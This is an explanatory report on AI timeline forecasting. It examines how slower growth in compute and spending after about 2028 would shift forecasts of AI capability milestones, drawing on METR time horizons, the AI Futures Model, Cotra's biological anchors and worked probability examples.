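Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in 2025. They assumed that compute would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI reaches a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It reaches an 80% success rate on these tasks seven years later than the old trend implies.

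The delay is longer at 80% reliability because a model's time horizon is shorter at higher reliability. More doublings therefore remain before it reaches a given milestone when compute growth slows. For example, if compute growth falls from 3.5× to 1.4× a year, the doubling time rises from 7 months to 26. Each remaining doubling then adds 19 months of delay, so a milestone five doublings away slips by almost eight years.

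The model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed up this research without more chips. This assumption rules out a software feedback loop, so the forecast applies only until one begins. The version of the law that includes research staff gives the same result if staff and compute grow at similar rates, which the researchers consider plausible because both depend on money.

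### A tenfold cut in research compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. The model starts from METR's time-horizon trend, then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff and for AI that speeds up research. It separates coding from research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, once AI can do all the coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less because an AI company runs short of compute for experiments.

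In 2026, simulations with a modified version of the model compared two companies. One freezes its compute and staff. The other also cuts its compute to a tenth, spreading the cut evenly over experiments, AI researchers and training. The second company takes about six times as long as the first to get from one level of capability to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The modification applies algorithmic improvements only to new compute, because a company has to run new training to benefit from them. Many models of AI progress instead multiply all the training compute a company has ever used by its current algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a company has used 100 units of compute, and then its researchers double efficiency. Multiplication gives 200 units of effective compute at once, as if the discovery had improved training that finished years ago. With the modification, the company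 adds 200 units of effective compute if it uses 100 units next year, but only 20 if it can afford just 10.

Multiplication also handles a cut badly. If the cut applies to past compute, the company's best model becomes ten times worse overnight, though nobody has deleted it. If past compute stays intact, better algorithms keep upgrading all of it, and the cut seems to do little harm. The modified model instead adds up effective compute as the company spends it:

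growth rate of capability = (current training compute × A) / accumulated effective compute

Here, current training compute means FLOP per year. Cutting it tenfold immediately reduces the growth rate to a tenth. The growth rate then partly recovers because better algorithms make each new FLOP more effective.

The idea-production law gives an approximate formula for the final slowdown, N. After the recovery, capability and efficiency grow at the same rate. To reach a given capability with a tenth of the compute and at 1/N of the former speed, the company needs algorithms that are 10/N times as efficient. Finding them is harder by a factor of (10/N)^β, and a tenth of the experiment compute makes research slower by 10^λ. So

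N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β, which gives N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, N is 5.6, close to the central estimate. If λ is 0.95, as in the earlier table for the idea-production law, N is 9.4. A company that depends more on experiments loses more from the cut.

The result varies somewhat with timing. The median slowdown was about 5× when the cut came two years before AI could do all the coding. The range mainly reflects uncertainty about the current pace of software progress. The value of λ comes partly from a poll of AI researchers. The model treats progress as one continuous training run. If some advances require training a new model from scratch, a company with a tenth of the compute would fall further behind than it does in the model.

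The modeled sixfold slowdown results from a tenfold cut in compute and is not a forecast for a plateau in AI spending. It is measured against a company that has already stopped growing but does not make the cut, so it comes on top of any effect of a plateau. During a plateau, developers keep their existing systems and replace old chips with better ones. Only an industry collapse or a deliberate restriction on compute would resemble the tenfold cut.

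### How far progress trails compute

In a reply to *Slowdown After 2028*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that progress trails compute by two to three years. If compute growth slows greatly by 2029, he expects progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032.

Part of the delay comes from training. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger system, including how to fix its infrastructure, avoid failed runs and find enough data. The rest comes from research. A company with a fixed number of chips can keep finding new methods for some time before returns diminish. Companies that are no longer expanding can also make better use of their existing staff and chips. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that if all growth in compute and hiring stopped, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its former rate.

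The idea-production law can give a shorter delay. If efficiency had been growing 3× a year and β is 1, its growth rate halves 11 months after experiment compute stops growing. The halving would take two to three years if β were about 0.3–0.45, meaning that ideas get harder to find more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues leave the transition out of their forecast because, at past growth rates, efficiency adjusts to changes in compute within months. They acknowledge that real companies also need time to train and release models.

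Greenblatt's delay starts when compute growth slows. That could happen well after spending levels off, because the stock of chips would still be growing. A plateau in spending could therefore have no noticeable effect on AI capabilities for several years.

### The same slowdown under different assumptions

The table shows what share of its earlier logarithmic growth rate effective compute would keep if compute growth fell from 3.5× to 1.4× a year. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency had been growing 3× a year and that experiment compute and training compute slow equally.

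| Years after compute slows | Efficiency still grows 3× a year | Efficiency growth fades slowly (β = 0.3) | Efficiency growth fades quickly (β = 1) | Efficiency growth follows compute at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 27% |
| 1 | 61% | 52% | 42% | 27% |
| 3 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 27% |
| 5 | 61% | 38% | 29% | 27% |
| 10 | 61% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

The right-hand column shows the model by Whitfill and colleagues. The middle columns use the same law but include the transition, so they begin at 61% and approach 27%. After five years, effective compute has grown 1,300-fold in the most optimistic column, 230-fold or 73-fold in the middle columns, and 24-fold in the right-hand column. On the old trend, it would have grown almost 130,000-fold.

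Nesov's projection fits every column because it covers only training compute, whose growth slows to 27% of its former pace in all of them. The AI Futures Model would probably start near the middle columns. It uses a similar law, but in it AI researchers could keep efficiency growing faster than experiment compute alone would allow. If a company kept training its best model, the pace would also not drop to 61% immediately, because effective compute accumulates. At these growth rates, half of that initial drop would take about four months.

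The table's figures for the first two years depend heavily on β, while those for the tenth year depend much more on whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress at all.

### Time horizons in 2026

In early 2026, progress on METR's tasks was faster than forecasters had expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra had guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

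In November, METR published an update based on longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would reach a working month around mid-2027, compared with 2029 under the old trend and 2033 under the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

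A doubling every 3.6 months is growth of 10× a year, almost twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If time horizons grew in proportion to compute, OpenAI's compute would also have grown about 10× a year. Epoch AI estimated that it grew about 4× a year, so something other than total compute must have sped up progress.

Reinforcement learning is one possible explanation. *METR Time Horizons* noted the 10× pace early in 2026 and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of compute spending. If this explanation is right, a one-time catch-up in reinforcement learning inflated the recent trend. However, the pace had not visibly slowed by November.

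The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems well measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves are less certain. Counting failed attempts by people raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time.

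AI has progressed more slowly on ordinary work than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those extrapolations with data from inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's measured time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff, and none met its standard for an employee. The Whitfill model forecasts performance on METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks, so even an accurate forecast could be of little use in predicting when AI can do such jobs.

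### The capabilities index and help from AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows faster progress. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites a recent trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's models. METR estimates that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. After redrawing METR's graph, dprkay suggested that the data also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a smaller lasting acceleration to 1.63 times the earlier slope.

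METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, which conflicts with the assumption that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that compute cannot be as strict a bottleneck as some economists believe, because more labour roughly doubled the pace of progress. He still considers it plausible that compute will limit research later, or that many future methods will work only in larger training runs. Some of the acceleration may also have come from progress becoming easier, as it did with reinforcement learning.

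If labour matters this much, efficiency growth might not fall as far as the 27% case after a compute slowdown. But AI systems that do research run on chips, so slower compute growth would also limit how many of them a company could add.

The AI Futures Model accounts for help from AI, but it predicted a much smaller speed-up than METR's findings imply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate the implied speed-up as 1.7×. Less than three months earlier, even the version of the model with the most aggressive assumptions put the probability of a speed-up that large in November 2026 below 4%. When the group rebuilt the model in 2025, it deliberately lowered the speed-up it expected before AI could do all the coding. The group has not settled on an explanation for the error. The estimate for a tenfold cut uses the same model, so it may understate how much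 progress a company with little compute could make using AI labour.

### OpenAI's plans for compute

OpenAI's spending plans have grown since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*) reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and that a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion. Hess (2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*) gives $750 billion by 2030.

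Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimates that OpenAI's announced contracts come to a lower figure, $614 billion by 2030, with annual spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to Yang's Chinese-language report *Bernstein: OpenAI's spending on computing infrastructure may reach $614 billion by 2030* (2026). His estimate assumes that every contract goes ahead on schedule. OpenAI can sign more contracts before 2031, so its spending could keep growing after that year.

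The plans also exceed what Nesov expected an AI company to sustain if AI improved little from its 2025 level. He expected a $200 billion project every two years, with about 5 gigawatts of power, and doubted that companies were planning sites that large for 2028. But in August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank subsidiary (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost about $410 billion. A lease does not guarantee that the whole campus will open by a particular date.

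Even the largest of these plans implies slower growth. Epoch AI found OpenAI's compute spending growing 3× a year in late 2026. If the $856 billion covers 2026 to 2030, spending could triple every year only if it started at about $7 billion, less than the $9 billion that OpenAI projected for research compute alone in 2025. If OpenAI instead spends $40 billion in 2026, a plausible round number, the same total allows spending to grow about 1.8× a year. With price-performance rising 1.4× a year, compute would grow 2.5× a year, about two-thirds of its recent pace on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI may raise its plans again, but under the current ones, its compute growth would slow well before spending reached a plateau.

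## What a slowdown does to forecasts of arrival dates

A slowdown changes the shape of a forecast as well as its dates. If effective compute grows quickly until 2030 and slowly afterwards, very capable AI may be more likely to arrive in 2028 than in any single year of the 2030s, but still more likely to arrive after 2030 than before.

### From required compute to dates

Many forecasts start with a guess about how much effective compute it would take to train a very capable AI system. Nobody knows the amount, so forecasters spread their probability over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). As effective compute grows, developers cross part of that range each year. The chance of arrival in a given year is the probability that the requirement lies in the part they cross that year:

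chance of arrival in year t = F(xₜ) − F(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the base-10 logarithm of effective compute at the end of year t, and F(x) is the probability that the requirement is no higher than x.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the requirement for building a system lies within a particular order of magnitude. If developers cross that order of magnitude in one year, the chance of arrival that year is 10%. If they take three years, the chance is about 3% a year. A slowdown therefore spreads the same probability over more years without making the system harder to build.

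### Cotra's biological anchors

Researchers have long based such forecasts on the human brain. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* was the first full version of the calculation above. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

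Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Her lowest estimate, about 10²⁸ FLOP, was based on the computation a human brain performs while growing to adulthood. Her highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was based on the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave 65% of the weight to three estimates for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. She gave a 10% chance that all her estimates were too low.

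Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes Cotra's spending assumptions. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based this cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. After that, spending would grow only as fast as GDP, at 3% a year.

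At those rates, spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and the compute requirement to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. If the requirement halves every three years, growth in effective compute slows from 2.4× to 1.7× a year once spending reaches the cap, which is 63% of its former pace on a logarithmic scale. The cap applies to a single training run, so total AI investment could pass 1% of US GDP, as it probably did in 2026, without any run coming close to the cap.

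Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The curve flattens late in the century. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains that her assumed limits on cheaper computation and better algorithms take effect after 45 to 50 years, which leaves GDP growth as the only source of further progress.

### How Cotra's inputs have fared

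Cotra's median arrival date was 2050 until she moved it to 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to her forecast of algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to grow about 30% a year, but Epoch AI's data implied 200%. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Effective compute grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×, almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

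Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise for it directly. But efficiency tends to improve faster at the frontier than at levels of performance AI reached long ago. She warned that she had spent less time on estimating algorithmic progress than on any other major input.

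Tom Davidson added the effects of AI-assisted research to the model in 2023, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's figures, the same model gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can.

But the corrected rate may be too high for the years after compute growth slows, because some of the measured efficiency growth may depend on larger training runs. If so, a model that caps spending but keeps efficiency growing at the recent 3× a year would underestimate the slowdown.

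Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Cotra's model for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. If she had given each input a range, the model would have shown a larger chance of early arrival. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

### A worked example

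Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year through 2029, close to the recent pace, and by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2030, which is about a doubling. The slower rate is near the pessimistic end of the earlier estimates, where efficiency gains slow along with compute.

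Each order of magnitude carries a 10% chance of arrival, so the yearly chance is 10% through 2029 and 3% afterwards. The total reaches 30% by the end of 2029. From there, the median is 20 points away, which takes 20 ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 years, so it falls in 2036. Reaching 90% takes 60 ÷ 3 = 20 years from the end of 2029, until the end of 2049.

| | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in each year, 2027–2029 | 10% | 10% |
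| Chance of arrival in 2030 | 10% | 3% |
| Likeliest years | 2027–2036, all equal | 2027–2029 |
| Median | End of 2031 | 2036 |
| Average | End of 2031 | 2037 |
| 90% point | End of 2035 | End of 2049 |
| Hazard rate in 2029 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Hazard rate in 2030 | 14% | 4% |

The mode is the most likely year. With the slowdown, 2027, 2028 and 2029 tie for the mode, and each is more than three times as likely as any later year. The median, the date by which there is a 50% chance of arrival, falls seven years after that period because there are many more slow years than fast ones, and their small chances add up.

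The slowdown delays the later dates in the forecast more than the earlier ones, because more slow years come before them. It delays the median by about five years and the 90% point, the date by which arrival is 90% likely, by 14 years. The chance of arrival after 2040 rises from zero to 37%.

The hazard rate is the chance that the system arrives in a given year if it has not arrived earlier. In 2030 it is 3% ÷ 70%, or about 4%, because there was a 30% chance of arrival before then. The rate rises again later because, in the example, the requirement is at most ten orders of magnitude, so fewer possibilities remain as years pass without arrival. A forecaster who thought the requirement might be much higher would have a lower hazard rate in the 2040s and a longer tail of late arrival dates.

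A milder slowdown has a much smaller effect. If progress continues at 61% of its former pace, as in the optimistic case where algorithms keep improving at their old rate, the median arrival date is early 2033 and the 90% point is late 2039.

People often confuse the mode of a forecast with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

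### When the ceiling's date is uncertain

The chance of arrival drops suddenly from 10% to 3% only because the example fixes the date of the slowdown. If the slowdown is instead equally likely to start at the beginning of any year from 2028 to 2032, the yearly chance falls gradually, from 10% in 2027 to 8.6%, 7.2%, 5.8%, 4.4% and 3% in the next five years. The median stays in 2036, and the 90% point moves by only a few months.

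In its 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI used both an uncertain ceiling and a gradual approach to it:

spending = L × (1 − e^(−S/L))

S is what developers would spend if the old trend continued, and L is the most they could spend. Actual spending is 63% of L when S equals L, and 86% when S is twice L. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the most that anyone would spend on a training run was 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. If spending grows 2.5× a year, it takes five years to rise from the bottom of that range to the top.

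### How a feedback loop can produce two peaks

The software feedback loop could speed up progress again after spending has levelled off. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it takes off at the start of 2033 and raises progress to two orders of magnitude a year. In each of the next three years, the chance of arrival is

0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 3% = 8.1%

The forecast yearly chance of arrival now peaks at 10% in 2027–2029, dips to 3% in 2030–2032, and peaks again at about 8% in 2033–2035. After that, it is only about 2%. The median moves from 2036 to 2034, but the 90% point moves only from the end of 2049 to mid-2048, because the loop never takes off in 70% of cases.

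If the loop could start in any year of the 2030s, the second peak would flatten into a low hump. If it started before spending slowed, there would be no dip. In the simulations behind *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the time from AI that fully automates AI research to superintelligence ranges from months to much longer, because in some cases the loop dies out and progress has to wait for more compute.

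### Reaching 2030 without arrival

With the slowdown, the average wait at the start of 2027 is 10.7 years. If the system has not arrived by the start of 2030, seven orders of magnitude remain, so on average developers have 3.5 left to cross, which takes 11.7 years at the slower pace. The expected wait is then a year longer than it was three years earlier, and the new median date is 2041.

The wait grows because the years of fast progress have passed. Without a slowdown, it would have fallen from 5 years to 3.5. A forecaster who had not expected the slowdown would have to move their median even further, from the end of 2031 to 2041, and their 80% interval would widen from 8 years to almost 19. In a reply to readers, AI Futures Project similarly says its uncertainty could increase if AI seems further away, partly because compute and staff would be growing more slowly by then.

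The time that passes without transformative AI is also evidence about how much compute it requires. The example rules out every amount of compute that developers have passed. Epoch AI made a softer adjustment in 2023. It counted how long developers had trained at each scale without producing transformative AI, two years at about 10²³ FLOP and one at 10²⁵, and lowered the probability of requirements near those levels without ruling them out.

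Forecasters in 2030 would also have other evidence. If AI systems were already doing nearly all AI research without human help, most of the remaining probability should lie within the next order of magnitude or two, and the expected wait could be short even after a slowdown.

### The shape of published forecasts

Published forecasts are often even more lopsided than the example.

| Forecast | What arrives | 10% point | Median | 90% point |
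|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2031 | 2052 | After 2100 |
| Epoch AI's model, 2023 | Transformative AI | 2025 | 2029 | 2084 |
| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2027 | Mid-2032 | 2085 |

Epoch AI's model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. These figures imply that, if transformative AI has not yet arrived, the chance of it arriving in a given year averages about 5% from 2030 to 2050 and 1% for the rest of the century. Epoch AI did not present this as its overall view, and noted that such models can overstate the chance of very late dates because they leave out economic feedback.

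Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, started from a model whose median arrival date was late 2030 and whose 90th percentile was 2062. He moved both dates later, mainly to allow for errors in the model and shortages of data.

Dates from different forecasts are hard to compare because they refer to different events. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, but only 3.75% for transformative AI, which the tournament defined by a jump in economic growth. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave medians of 2047 and 2116 for two definitions of AGI.

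### This decade or much later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AGI would probably either arrive this decade or take much longer. He reasoned that developers were raising spending, moving to specialised chips and expanding research all at once, and could not repeat most of those gains. He thought people could reasonably disagree about the median date, but that the most likely year should be around the end of the decade or earlier. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, argued similarly in 2025 that shortages of money, power, chips and researchers would probably slow progress around 2030 if AI had not become transformative by then.

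The worked example has this shape, although "much later" covers more than two decades and no year in that period is much more likely than the others. The argument addresses how fast developers cross the range but leaves open how much of the probability lies in the part they will cross quickly, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether AGI is likely this decade.

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that fully automating remote work would take decades. He thought AI still lacked important abilities that would take much more compute to develop, and doubted that AI research could speed itself up greatly without more compute and data. In the example, this is like moving the range of requirements from 0–10 orders of magnitude away to 5–15. That shift delays the median by 5 years without a slowdown, but by almost 17 years with one, to 2053. People who disagree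 moderately about how hard AGI is can therefore disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

### The AI Futures Project's latest forecast

The AI Futures Project expects the feedback loop to take hold before any slowdown. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

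Their views have changed quickly. In the first months of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he still gave only a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The largest reason for the November change was METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

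Lifland and colleagues got July or September 2027 by extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste, and mid-2028 by extending the speed-up that AI company staff report. When they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but it was later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026. Most of their methods extend a short recent trend, and several depend on data from Anthropic, so the agreement between the results is weaker evidence than it looks.

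The group has also expected compute growth to slow. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, the scenario's rapid rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI.

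The hazard rate also falls in the August forecast of another member, Brendan Halstead. AI Futures Project reports that he gave a 60% chance of full automation of coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That implies an average hazard rate of about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year over the next five years. Slower growth in compute is one possible reason for the fall. Uncertainty about how hard the problem was would also be enough to lower the rate, because the longer full automation took to arrive, the more likely it would be that the problem was hard.

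### Forecasters have called ceilings too early

In 2022, CSET predicted a compute slowdown that did not happen. The superforecasters in that year's tournament were also too cautious. Hadshar reports that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI put the largest run of 2023 at about $61 million. Some had argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million and that rapid growth could not last.

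The superforecasters also expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years after 2024. With their forecasts of spending, hardware prices and efficiency, Cotra's model gives a median arrival date of about 2090, 40 years later than hers. The slower spending growth they forecast was the largest cause of the difference.

In the worked example, postponing the slowdown by one year moves the median arrival date from 2036 to 2034. Postponing it by two years moves the median to the end of 2031, the same as with no slowdown, but the 90% point is still in 2045. A late slowdown can therefore produce a long tail without moving the median. A forecaster who is unsure when the slowdown will start should be more confident that the tail is long than that the median is late.

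The ceiling also depends on what AI can do. *Slowdown After 2028* expects spending to stop rising only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success. Investors are most willing to pay for the rest of the requirement if AI has nearly reached it by 2030, so the slowdown is most likely when the requirement is far away. This makes the forecast more lopsided than the example, which treats the ceiling and the requirement as independent.

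### Breakthroughs that need little compute

In response to Cotra's report, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a new approach could make her compute estimates irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he said, people would probably find a better approach before then. Astral Codex Ten calls his case for earlier dates sound, but argues that existing methods turned out to work faster than Cotra expected and that no such new approach had appeared by early 2026. It counts the 2024 arrival of models that use more computation per answer as a change in the trend, but not a break with the old approach.

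The chance of a breakthrough that makes the remaining compute unnecessary matters more after a slowdown. In the worked example, adding a 2% chance of such a breakthrough each year moves the median from 2036 to early 2034, and the 90% point from the end of 2049 to early 2048. This chance accounts for about a seventh of the hazard rate in 2029 but nearly a third in 2030, when progress through compute has slowed.

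A constant 2% may be too low if researchers who can no longer scale up put more effort into finding alternatives, or too high if they need large experiments to recognise a good idea.

### Whether compute is the right measure

Cotra's estimates of the requirement differ by 13 orders of magnitude, so the result depends heavily on how much weight each one gets. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky defended her method as a way to set limits on plausible dates. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* recalls a modelling project in which different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than three orders of magnitude apart. In the worked example, an error that large shifts the forecast date by three years before the slowdown and by ten years after it.

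Effective compute may also leave out too much, since two systems with the same amount can differ in what they learned and how much computation they use per answer. The AI Futures Project, whose own model relies on effective compute, calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

In August 2026 the group therefore tried setting the requirement for fully automated coding with three different measures: the length of tasks that AI can complete, AI company revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Uplift has a more obvious target, because full automation implies a very large speed-up.

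In the simplest version of the uplift forecast, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that the excess doubled every five months, and that full automation required 20×. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts full automation in spring 2028.

All three methods gave similar dates, but they were not fully independent. The same forecasters chose the inputs for each, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. A slowdown also affects forecasts based on uplift or revenue. If compute grows more slowly, the next doubling may take more than five months, and a simple extension of the trend would miss the change. The group's full model therefore converts all three measures back into effective compute, so that slower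 growth in compute also delays its forecast dates.
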